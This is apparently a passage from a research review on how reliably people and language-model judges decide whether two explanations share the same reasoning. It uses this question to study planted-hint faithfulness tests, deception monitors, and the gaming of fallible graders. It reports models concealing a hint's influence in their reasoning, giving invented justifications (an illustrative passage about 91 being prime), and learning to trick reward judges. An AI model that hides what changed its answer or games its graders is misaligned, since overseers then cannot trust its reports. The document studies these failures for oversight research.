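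If the judge makes errors at the same rates in the main test, and a share p of the chosen pairs truly differ, it will call 0.82p + 0.26(1 − p) of them different. Solving for p gives about 2% for random choice, 25% for full-text embeddings, 39% for summary embeddings and 48% for Reasoning Path Divergence. The metric's advantage over random choice would then be even larger than in the judge's uncorrected results.

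However, the correction relies on a false-alarm rate estimated from only 50 matching pairs, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 40%. The rate may also depend on how the pairs were chosen. Reasoning Path Divergence looks for solutions with dissimilar summaries, and the judge reads those same summaries, which the same language model wrote. If a summary makes an ordinary solution look unusual, the metric will tend to select that solution and the judge will tend to label it as different. If the false-alarm rate were 40% on the pairs the metric selects, only about 31% of those pairs would truly differ.

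In the same paper, Qwen3-14B examined all the solutions to each of about 1,600 problems before the test and found only one strategy for 58% of the problems. The 100 test problems were a random sample of the 1,600. If the 58% figure is right, only about 42% of the test problems had a differing pair to find, and even a perfect method would score about 50% with this judge. A score of 53% would then be about as high as any method could be expected to score, and the judge's scores could not distinguish a very good method from a perfect one. No one reports checking the 58% figure against human labels.

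The judge's instructions may also have caused some of its errors. They tell it to assume that all the solutions share a high-level strategy and to look for differences within that strategy, but to count only differences that are completely distinct high-level choices. A careful human rater would struggle to follow both rules.

Some evidence for the metric doesn't depend on the judge. The researchers trained a small model on sets of 100 problems with three solutions each, choosing each set by a different method, and gave it 16 attempts at each problem in a hard mathematics test. The model solved 79.3% of the test problems at least once when trained on the set chosen using Reasoning Path Divergence, and 77.2% to 77.8% when trained on the others. That suggests the metric finds something useful, but training can benefit from varied solutions even if many of the chosen pairs share a solution method.

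### Judges of short answers

Judges are much more reliable when they only have to decide whether a short answer matches a reference. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts and 54 language models scored 1,994 answers to questions about documents as wrong, partly right or right. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.80. The best models reached 0.80 to 0.81 with the experts, and 27 of the 54 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or slightly better.

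Other tests give similar results. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a panel of five language models agreed with human evaluation on 184 of 200 answers to questions about scientific papers, with a kappa of 0.80. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a judge of free-form answers about medical images agreed with one annotator on 193 of 200 items, with a kappa of 0.93. The annotator didn't know the judge's verdicts, and the judge had accepted half the items. All seven disagreements were in a few small categories of question, and in most of them the judge rejected an answer that the annotator accepted.

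Short answers suit these judges for several reasons. "The FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" name the same thing, so the judge doesn't have to decide how much similarity is enough. Most cases are easy because a wrong answer usually names something else. The reference answer also sets the level of detail, and a judge can ignore anything the question didn't ask for.

Explanations lack all three advantages, and errors accumulate when an explanation contains several considerations. If a judge matched single considerations correctly 96.5% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would match every consideration correctly in 84% of lists of five and 70% of lists of ten. Finding the considerations in each explanation would introduce more errors.

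Accurate answer matching can't replace comparing the reasons either. When Raina and colleagues had people rate GPT-5.4's legal reasoning, the ratings for completeness had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model predicted the court's decision correctly. This is only weak evidence that completeness and correctness are unrelated, because the raters agreed so little about completeness that a real link would be hard to detect. Still, the correctness of the model's conclusions did not help predict these ratings.

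### Judges of reasoning in 2026

Automatic judges can agree closely with people on long texts. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a judge classified a model's reasoning about a mathematics problem as mainly trying to solve it or mainly concluding that it had no solution. On 100 texts, the judge's kappa with each of two authors was 0.94, and the authors' kappa with each other was 0.96. The two answers were clearly distinct, and evidence for one or the other was probably spread through the whole text.

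Giving the judge a short list of possible strategies also helps, though less. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) used an automatic judge to sort responses into two named strategies or an invalid category. The judge matched human labels 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

Judges agree less when a response can be valid in ways the categories don't anticipate. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) studied problems such as allocating houses according to people's preferences. Three judges, including the newer models GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, had a kappa of 0.82 on one task but only 0.64 when judging the reasoning strategy. Much of the disagreement came from valid arguments that differed from the textbook one. Such arguments also cause trouble for scorers using an answer key.

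The newer models were no closer to human judgment in that study. One author read 36 responses and decided which goal each had put first. Agreement with the author (kappa) was 0.86 for the older Gemini-2.5-Flash, and 0.72 and 0.76 for the two newer judges, though 36 responses are too few to rank the models. The disagreements were mainly over whether an argument for giving everyone a house implied a goal that it never stated. A more capable model won't necessarily infer unstated goals the way a particular person would.

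Automatic judging against a reference solution is still somewhat less reliable than human grading in at least one technical field. In *QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an automatic judge marked ten models' free-form answers about computer design. The judge agreed with experts 85.5% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 90.8% of the time.

A current judge can do better when given specific written criteria. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol checked an AI assistant's responses against a list of criteria. Its decisions on which responses passed agreed with those of three annotators 88.9% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 86.3% of the time. The 88.9% may be agreement with the annotators' majority vote, as it was for the individual criteria. If so, the comparison slightly favors the judge, because a majority vote contains fewer random mistakes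 than one person's marks.

These judges each assessed one response at a time. Comparing two explanations also requires matching their contents, and *Reasoning Path Divergence* tested only Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from 2025, on that task. The study of human and AI authorship used a more recent judge, which matched reasons about as well as a person, but the annotators were checking groups that the judge had already proposed.

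### Order, length and wording

Swapping two explanations doesn't change whether they express the same reasoning, so a reliable judge should give the same verdict in either order. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) tested this on a simpler question, whether the word "just" has the same use in two sentences. Across 8,100 sentence pairs, the average difference between the two orders was at most 0.039 for every model and below 0.016 for all but three.

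Swapping the two sentences in each pair can have a small average effect even when it changes many verdicts, because changes from "same" to "different" cancel out changes in the opposite direction. The share of pairs whose verdict changes is the more useful measure.

Han and colleagues dealt with order effects by running each judge twice, once with the reference first and once with the answer first, and averaging the scores. Averaging cancels out a consistent preference for one position, but it can hide an unstable judgment. A judge that gives full marks in one order and none in the other gets the same average as a judge that gives half marks both times.

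Even a formula can give different scores depending on which solution comes first. Reasoning Path Divergence averages over the steps of the shorter solution, and when both have the same number of steps, its published procedure uses whichever comes first. Such ties must be common, since each solution is summarized in three to five steps.

Length also affects the metric. Adding steps to the longer solution gives each step in the shorter one more possible matches, so the distance can only fall or stay the same. A padded solution may therefore look more similar than it is. Word overlap has the opposite bias, because extra words in one text lower the score even if they add nothing. Han and colleagues note that earlier research found that language-model judges favour longer responses when choosing the better of two, but this preference doesn't necessarily make a judge more likely to call two explanations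 the same.

The clearest effects of wording come from differences in style. Gunjal and Durrett found that people accepted more of their classifier's matches when the language model had seen an example reference list and imitated its style. The language model in McCabe and colleagues' test judged a fifth of the pairs that a person considered the same to be different, and the judge in *Reasoning Path Divergence* made this error on 13 of 50 pairs. Lee and colleagues had the same problem before they revised their instructions.

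Language-model judges often find differences where people see none, whereas word counting produces false matches when explanations share vocabulary. There are exceptions, since proof graders without a marking scheme tended to be too generous. These studies also don't separate wording from reasoning by varying one while holding the other fixed. The loan explanations proposed for human raters would do that for automatic judges too, and running every pair in both orders would take little extra work.

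## Tests of whether stated reasoning admits a known influence

In a planted-hint test, an experimenter adds a hint that changes a model's answer, and a judge decides whether the model's stated reasoning admits the hint's influence. The judge compares the reasoning with a known cause instead of another text. In the largest comparison, two methods of judging the same passages disagreed on about 27% of them, even though knowing the hint should make the task easier than deciding whether two explanations share their reasons.

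### How the test works

The design goes back to work by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and Yanda Chen and colleagues, also in 2025, applied it to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
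3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Judge whether the reasoning it wrote the second time admits that the hint influenced the answer.

The model's score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning admits the influence.

The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so a switch to the hinted answer is good evidence that the hint caused it, but models sometimes change their answers anyway. Chua and Evans found that this happened 1% to 5% of the time, while hints typically made reasoning models switch 10% to 30% of the time. Suppose 3% of answers would have changed anyway, a third of those would have landed on the hinted option, and 20% of answers switched to it in the test. About one switch in 20 would then be unrelated to the hint, and a model that didn't mention the hint in those cases would be penalized for an accurate account.

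*CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance, and by keeping only questions the model first answered correctly.

### Three scores for the same answers

Young gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 498 questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times on the five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt. Young then classified the reasoning behind these answers in three ways:

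- **Text patterns.** A program looks for phrases such as "professor believes" or "answer key database". It counted 74.4% of the passages as faithful.
- **Patterns plus a panel.** Any passage that matches a pattern counts as faithful. Three language models vote on the rest. This method counted 82.6% as faithful.
- **Claude Sonnet 4.** One language model judges every passage. It counted 69.7% as faithful.

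The kappa for agreement between the second and third methods was only 0.28. The table shows, for each kind of hint, how often each method classified a passage as faithful.

| What the hint says | Switched answers | Patterns plus panel | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
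| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Young's companion study, which reports the models' behaviour in more detail, concludes that models are least likely to admit the influence of social pressure, meaning a professor's opinion or the model's own earlier answer. Sonnet's verdicts support this conclusion, but by the other method, models admit the influence of the professor's opinion most often.

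For the professor hint, kappa was just 0.06. The patterns and panel classed the reasoning as faithful in 883 cases where Sonnet didn't, and the reverse happened in only 2. The published percentages imply that the methods agreed that about 1,095 passages were faithful and about 54 were not. Given how often each method classed passages as faithful, kappa could hardly have been higher. Random mistakes would have produced disagreements in both directions, so the two methods probably applied different standards.

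### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young's explanation is that the text patterns detect whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while Sonnet looks for reasoning that presents the hint as a reason for the answer. Suppose a question asks which of 87, 89, 91 and 93 is prime. A model correctly answers 89. When the experimenter adds that a professor believes the answer is 91, the model switches to 91 and writes this invented passage:

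> A professor believes the answer is 91. I checked this myself, and 91 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 11, so it is prime.

The passage passes the first test because it contains "professor believes". It fails the second because it presents the answer as the result of an independent check. The hint may well be why the check skips 7, but the passage doesn't mention this influence. The model could have passed both tests by writing that it got 89 but would trust the professor.

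Young considers both standards defensible. An overseer can learn from a mention that a hint was present, which may be enough to prompt a closer look. But the second standard is better for deciding whether the reasoning admits what changed the answer. The experimenter has already seen the answer switch, so a claim to have reached the new answer independently is probably false.

The difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it doesn't explain every disagreement. When the hint was in data attached to the question, Sonnet counted more admissions than pattern matching did. In one of Young's examples, a model wrote that answer D best fitted "the expected format". The phrase matched no pattern, but Sonnet classified it as a reference to the hint. Sonnet had been told what the hint was and that the model had switched to the hinted answer, so it may have counted the phrase as an admission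 when an ordinary reader would not.

The method that combines patterns with a panel also mixes the two standards. Like Sonnet, the panel had instructions to judge reliance, but it received only passages that matched no pattern. If the patterns were the same as in the first method, the panel accepted about a third of those passages. A fairer comparison would have the panel judge all 10,276 passages.

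### Rankings that depend on the classifier

The method also changes which models look most faithful. The last column of this table uses Sonnet's verdicts but gives each kind of hint equal weight, no matter how often it changed the model's answer.

| Model | Patterns plus panel | Sonnet | Sonnet, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) | 69.5% (3rd) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) | 74.6% (1st) |
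| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% (5th) | 84.9% (2nd) | 65.1% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) | 72.6% (2nd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) | 39.8% (12th) |

Across all 12 models, the rankings in the first two columns have a correlation of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). The rankings are stable only near the top and bottom, although the companion study describes them as stable.

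Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh to third without any change in Sonnet's verdicts. Sonnet accepted 96% of Qwen's reasoning about the grader hint but only 24% about the professor hint, so Qwen's overall score depends heavily on how often each hint changed its answer.

These scores also don't account for how often hints change a model's answer. Hints changed Qwen3.5-27B's answer 44.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% for Seed-1.6-Flash. Multiplying each rate by the share of switches that Sonnet classified as unfaithful gives roughly 14% for both models. Unfaithful switches are therefore about equally common in the two models, although one ranks seventh and the other last.

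Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that the model DeepSeek-R1 admitted the influence of hints 39% of the time. Young's figures for the same model are 74.8% with Sonnet as the judge and 94.8% with patterns and a panel. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and updates to the model could all have contributed to the difference. Results can be much closer when the hint and the standard are similar. Chua and Evans told their judge that the reasoning had to describe how the hint changed the answer, not just repeat the hint. They found that DeepSeek-R1 did this 59% of the time when the hint was a professor's opinion, and Young's figure with Sonnet as the judge is 62%.

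### What the judges could see

The panel and Sonnet had the same instructions, but the panel received at most 4,000 characters of each passage and Sonnet received up to 8,000, with the middle of longer passages cut out. The median passage by Qwen3.5-27B had 2,888 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 11,500 characters at about four per token, so almost a third of it would have been cut from Sonnet's copy. Admissions in the missing text could explain some of the model's fall from first to seventh. But OLMo-3.1-32B wrote even longer passages and did better with Sonnet than with the panel, so the cuts can't explain all the changes in rank.

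Sonnet also had to answer in no more than 10 tokens, while each panel member could use up to 2,000 and so could reason about a difficult passage before voting.

The rate of admission also depends on whether the judge reads the reasoning or the final answer. In the companion study, a keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers they would show a user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. But the instructions asked for the final answer as a single letter, so a model that followed them exactly could not mention a hint there.

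Young had no human labels, which is the study's most serious limitation. Without them, the comparison shows that at least one method must often be wrong under any single definition of faithfulness, but not which one. Young recommends reporting the range of scores from several classifiers, which would discourage readers from trusting a single number. But the range from 69.7% to 82.6% is not a margin of error, because the classifiers at its two ends measure partly different things.

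### Checks against human labels

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, labelled 100 switched answers by hand and compared their labels with those of two language-model judges. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning explicitly said that the hint had influenced the answer. The published error rates imply these counts:

| | Human label: admits influence | Human label: does not |
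|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-20b says it admits influence** | 5 | 9 |
| **gpt-oss-20b says it does not** | 11 | 75 |
| **GPT-4o says it admits influence** | 4 | 1 |
| **GPT-4o says it does not** | 12 | 83 |

The smaller judge, gpt-oss-20b, labeled 80 passages correctly, and GPT-4o labeled 87 correctly. Labeling every passage "does not" would have been correct for 84. The judges' counts correspond to kappas of about 0.22 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.33 for GPT-4o.

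The smaller judge counted 14 admissions, close to the researchers' 16, but nine of its 14 were wrong. A judge can therefore estimate a model's overall score well and still be poor at finding the passages that admit an influence.

These judges are now old, and 16 admissions are too few to measure their accuracy precisely. Still, both judges missed most of the admissions despite having a strict definition. Sonnet may likewise have misapplied its stricter standard.

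A larger check had a better result. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted thoughts in a model's reasoning and then asked the model to explain its output. Three annotators who had not helped design the method sorted 500 of these explanations into three categories, including disclosure and evasion. An automatic judge matched the annotators' majority label for 93.6% of the explanations. That figure isn't corrected for chance, and a judge could reach it fairly easily if nearly all the explanations belonged to one category.

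The annotators disagreed most about weak, indirect references, such as a model saying it "had some concerns" about including something. Some counted this as disclosure and others as evasion. Human labels would therefore not settle every passage in Young's data on which the classifiers disagree, but they would show how many of those passages are clear to people.

### A stated decision to follow the hint

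In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They planted information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and counted the reasoning as admitting its influence only if it stated a decision to adapt the answer to those preferences, not if it just mentioned them.

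In one example, a user asks for arguments to make at a county meeting about resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers give GPT-OSS-120B old messages that suggest the user's politics, presented as if the model had looked them up. The model argues for accepting the refugees when the messages are liberal and emphasises the costs when they are conservative. In both cases, its reasoning describes the task as giving balanced arguments. Without the messages, the model refuses to answer, so comparing the liberal and conservative versions gives better evidence of the messages' influence than comparing either version with the refusal.

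Gema and colleagues had two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, judge the reasoning of 15 models by the same written rules. The judges' agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.75. GPT-5.6-Luna found more stated decisions than Claude Haiku 4.5 did for all 15 models, so shared rules did not remove differences in strictness. The judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 in Young's study. Shared rules may explain the higher correlation, but the studies also used different models and hints.

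Comparisons within a single judge's verdicts were more reliable. All 15 models stated a decision less often when the preferences came from a tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when they were in the user's message. The second judge reproduced the study's main findings. A judge that is too strict or too lenient can still detect a difference between two conditions if it is equally strict in both.

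### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava reject the assumption behind all these scores, that reasoning is unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. They argue that it may only be incomplete, because no short text can list everything that affected a model. To test whether a hint can work through reasoning that doesn't mention it, they gave models the original question, without the hint, along with reasoning written under the hint's influence. They measured the effect as the average of

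p(x, c_h) − p(x, c),

where x is the question without the hint, c is the reasoning the model wrote without it, c_h is the reasoning it wrote with it, and p is the probability of the hinted answer. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the effect was clearly different from zero for all three of the smaller models they tested. The reasoning was carrying some of the hint's influence without mentioning its source.

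*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful if the prompt affects the answer directly. The invented passage about 91 could count as faithful under this definition. If the incomplete check led the model to answer 91, the hint affected the answer through the text. An overseer could find the mistake by dividing 91 by 7, but would still not learn that the professor's opinion had caused it.

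## Consequences for oversight by comparison with a reference

Unlike an experimenter who plants a hint, someone overseeing a working system rarely knows what changed the model's answer. They may instead compare the system's stated reasoning with something they trust more, such as an expert's explanation, the reasoning of another model or another run, or the version of the reasoning that users see. Each comparison requires judging whether two explanations express the same reasoning, so the errors people and machines make in judging this limit what an overseer can learn.

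### What overseers compare reasoning with

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) compares a language-model judge's reasons directly with a human rater's. The judge reads an explanation of why a service recommended an item, passes or fails it, and gives a reason. When the judge and the rater both fail an explanation, a second model checks whether they gave the same reason. A mismatch counts as an error, and another model revises the judge's rubric to correct it. This catches right verdicts reached for the wrong reason, except when the judge and the rater both pass an explanation, because their reasons are then not compared.

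Experts can also supply a list of points. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) breaks each court case into a tree of issues. Ten language models and two independent groups of licensed Korean lawyers checked whether a model's reasoning covered each issue and reached the right conclusion on it. The paper concludes that scoring this way is reliable. But a response that reaches the right conclusion on an issue can earn credit for it despite weak reasoning.

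Without an expert explanation, an overseer can compare several models with one another. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), models named the three features that mattered most to their decisions on two tasks, monitoring prompts and recommending an advisor. The average overlap between two models' lists was 0.73 for the monitoring task and 0.68 for the advisor task. But when two models shared at least two features, they agreed more about the order in the advisor task (0.87) than in the monitoring task (0.78). The researchers tested separately whether the features matched the models' behaviour, since models can agree on an explanation that is wrong about all of them.

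Another run of the same model is the easiest reference to obtain, but its answers vary. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 44 questions about the same scientific paper eight times. The average embedding similarity between two runs' answers was 0.66. It was 0.75 for questions about which data and sources the paper used, while answers to questions that asked for explanations varied more. An overseer needs to know how much explanations normally vary between runs before treating a difference between two of them as a sign that something has changed.

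An overseer can also compare a model's reasoning with what it tells users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a user-facing response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or its actions. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, made a simpler comparison with data from the planted-hint tests, searching the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

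| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 3,402 | 5,820 |
| **Reasoning does not** | 48 | 1,236 |

The top right cell holds 55% of the 10,506 cases, ranging from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. These figures aren't rates of concealment, partly because the models were told to give a single letter as the final answer. The search terms also included ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer.

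Even an accurate account may not help users much. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that faithful reasoning can still make an error hard for readers to find. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve ten law-school-style reasoning problems with a model's answer alone, with its full reasoning or with a summary. People who saw the summary performed about as well as those who saw only the answer.

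### False alarms when real differences are rare

On a balanced test, the judge in *Reasoning Path Divergence* correctly identified 82% of differing pairs and 74% of matching ones. An overseer might run a judge with these rates on 1,000 pairs, of which 5% truly differ.

| | Truly differ | Truly match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged as different** | 41 | 247 | 288 |
| **Cleared as matching** | 9 | 703 | 712 |
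| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 41 of the 288 flags, or 14%, are real. The judge is no worse than it was on the balanced test, but there are now 19 matching pairs for every differing one, so wrongly flagging 26% of matching pairs produces far more false flags than real ones. For half the flags to be real, that rate would have to fall to about 4%.

A much lower false-alarm rate is possible on some tasks. The think tank AEI reports OpenAI's figures for a monitor that found deceptive reasoning in about 2.1% of responses by GPT-5-thinking. Of the responses the monitor flagged, 81% were deceptive, and it caught 84% of all deceptive responses. If those rates apply to the same responses, and 2.1% is the share flagged, the monitor would flag 21 of every 1,000 responses, 17 of them correctly, and would wrongly flag only about 0.4% of honest responses. Deciding whether a model has misrepresented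 its own work may be easier than deciding whether two methods are the same.

### Errors that add up over many steps

Comparing explanations one step at a time makes each judgment easier but requires more of them. If a judge matches each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten steps of an explanation right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To get all ten right 95% of the time, it would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each step.

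Errors may not be independent, so the share of explanations in which the judge gets every step right could range from 50%, if no explanation contains more than one error, to 95%, if the errors all fall in the same few explanations.

How often an overseer errs depends on how many mismatched steps are needed to flag an explanation. An overseer who flags any explanation with at least one step judged a mismatch will wrongly flag about 40% of the explanations that match completely, assuming independent errors. Requiring two mismatches reduces that to 9%. But an explanation can differ from the reference in just one step and still make a different argument, and the stricter rule will catch such an explanation only about 35% of the time.

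*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how often a judge agreed with human annotators. They decided separately whether 100 responses satisfied a total of 664 rubric items, and agreed on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. Each response had an average of 6.6 items, so if disagreements were independent, the judge would agree with the annotators on every item in only about half of the responses. When both linked an item to a particular step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time.

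This accumulation of errors affects total scores less, because a point wrongly given can cancel one wrongly withheld. It matters most to an overseer who needs to know whether one particular explanation matches the reference throughout.

### Pooling several judges

A majority vote can correct some errors. Three independent judges that are each right 78% of the time will produce a correct majority with probability

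0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22 ≈ 0.88.

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are.

Shared errors reduce this gain of ten percentage points, and voting gains nothing if the judges share all their errors. Suppose half of each judge's errors fall on pairs that all three get wrong, perhaps because they all misread an unusual notation, and the rest are independent. The majority is then right 85% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise accuracy above 89%, because every judge is wrong about the other 11% of pairs.

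Pooling judgments doesn't remove the problem of rare differences either. The table shows results on the same 1,000 pairs for one judge and for three independent judges with the same error rates.

| An overseer flags a pair if | Flagged | Truly differ | Share of flags that are real | Differences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge says "different" | 288 | 41 | 14% | 9 |
| At least two of three say so | 205 | 46 | 22% | 4 |
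| All three say so | 44 | 28 | 62% | 22 |

Real judges will do worse than the lower two rows, because language models learn from similar text and probably share some mistakes.

Judges can also pool their reasons. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses a model to merge the lists of problems that several models find in a piece of reasoning. The merging model is told not to solve the original problem or add new issues, and to keep the most specific description of each issue. This keeps vague criticism out of the final list, but the merging model has little chance of catching a mistake that all the judges made. It must also decide when two judges have described the same issue, which is itself a same-reasoning judgment.

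### What unreliable labels do to validation

All of these calculations use error rates measured against human labels, so if the labels are wrong, the error rates are too. Two annotators who are each right 89% of the time, with independent errors on evenly balanced pairs, will agree about 80% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with either of them only 89% of the time, and a judge that was right 86% of the time would seem to be right only 78% of the time.

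Noisy labels can also make a judge look better than it is. A judge that copied one annotator's mistakes would agree with that annotator every time, even though both would be wrong about 11% of the pairs. This could happen if both relied on wording that the two explanations share.

Label errors distort the results most when differences are rare. An annotator who is right about 95% of both kinds of pair would label about 48 of the 50 real differences correctly, but would also label about 48 matching pairs as different. Scored against these labels, a perfect judge would appear to miss half the differences.

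Labels of reasoning can be much noisier than this. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), two annotators classified models' reasoning as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Their kappa was 0.29 for a model trained to reason at length and 0.15 for one that wasn't. If annotators make independent errors, a perfect judge's kappa with one of them is roughly the square root of the annotators' kappa with each other. That would be about 0.54 and 0.39 here, so a low score against these labels would be weak evidence that a judge is poor.

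One response is to inspect the disagreements. OpenAI found that a grader of factual claims agreed with people only 75% of the time, but when staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to spot more real errors than the people did. This is a good reason not to treat the 75% as the grader's accuracy. But inspecting only disagreements can't reveal claims that both the grader and the people got wrong.

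### Which failures a better judge would fix

A comparison can mislead an overseer in three quite different ways. Take A's sentence, "91 is 7 times 13", as the reference explanation.

| What goes wrong | Example | Would a better judge fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge errs | A model writes B's paraphrase, and the judge calls it different. | Yes |
| The reference omits a valid route | A model uses Fermat's little theorem, and the judge correctly reports no match. | Not by comparing more accurately |
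| The text matches but did not produce the answer | A model recalls that 91 is not prime and then writes A's sentence as a justification. | No |

An excellent judge might recognise that the proof with Fermat's theorem is valid even though it differs from the reference. But the overseer would then be trusting the judge's mathematical ability, which the reference was supposed to make unnecessary. If the overseer relies on the reference alone, valid alternatives lose marks, as already happens when students are graded with scoring keys.

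Reference explanations also have faults. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) judged on average only 49% of human-written reference explanations for common-sense questions to give a valid line of reasoning. They also agreed less with one another about these references than about explanations written by models. One model's explanations were more similar to the references than another's (0.31 against 0.25), but a classifier that used them to choose answers was no more accurate (46.0% against 46.8%).

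Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found a similar weakness in references made by highlighting the important words in a text. Classifiers given only the highlighted words often failed to reproduce their original predictions. For a claim about the release date of the album *No Way Out*, for example, the annotator had not highlighted the album's title.

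The result of a comparison also depends on which expert supplies the reference. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) had people from six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, label texts and mark the words that supported their labels. The groups differed systematically in the words they marked, even when they chose the same label. The 16 models tested tended to match older and white annotators best. An overseer with references from only one group could mistake an ordinary difference in emphasis for faulty reasoning.

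No comparison of texts can detect reasoning that didn't produce the answer, and such reasoning may be common. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how often the steps that 16 models wrote were necessary for their answers. For most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, the steps were necessary less than 18% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on grade-school mathematics, they were necessary 54% of the time. Low rates are less surprising on easy tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, which a model can do without writing out steps. A step can also be unnecessary because another step repeats its content.

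*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) shows that a model's text can change little when its answer changes. The researchers examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. They removed each text's statement of what the answer was based on and compared the rest. The remaining texts had a similarity of 0.784, which is 96% of the similarity between texts with the same answer. In one case, both texts listed the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became reliably less similar when its answer changed. Similarity scores may miss small but decisive changes, and the part the researchers removed contained most of the difference. Still, an overseer who compared only the facts in these texts would find a match and miss what had decided the answer.

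### When similarity becomes a training reward

Developers can also train a model by rewarding it when its reasoning matches a reference. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* does this by crediting particular steps for satisfying rubric items. This gives the model more information about where its reasoning succeeded than rewarding only the final answer does.

But an error rate measured on ordinary explanations will be too low for explanations from a model trained on the judge's verdicts. If a judge catches 82% of differing explanations and its errors are independent, a model that tries ten different flawed explanations has an 86% chance (1 − 0.82¹⁰) of getting at least one accepted. Training then makes explanations like the accepted one more common. OpenAI warns more generally that models may learn to trick fallible graders because success earns a high reward.

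What a model learns depends on which differences the measure ignores. Nikolaou considers rewards for proofs that differ from known ones. A measure that counts renamed variables as a difference rewards renaming, one that counts detours rewards detours, and one that is sensitive to the level of detail rewards splitting a lemma into smaller ones. Rewards for similarity instead encourage a model to copy whatever features the measure detects. If A's sentence were the reference, a word-overlap reward would score "91 is not 7 times 13" higher than B's correct paraphrase.

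Even with a perfect judge, rewarding a model for matching one reference would teach it to abandon valid methods that the reference omits, and to write the expected reasons whether or not they produce its answers. A match with an expert's explanation is some evidence that the model considered the same things as the expert, but it is weaker evidence after such training because the model has learned to produce matches.

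Repeated checks during training can reveal some of this. The rubric study tested the judge on ten responses from each of ten stages of training, which is better than testing it only on responses from before training began. But the overall agreement of 89.3% could hide a decline, since agreement that fell steadily from 95% to 84% would average about the same. Ten responses per stage are also too few to measure a small decline. Developers would need larger samples at each stage and at least one measure of reasoning that played no part in the reward.

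### More references and narrower questions

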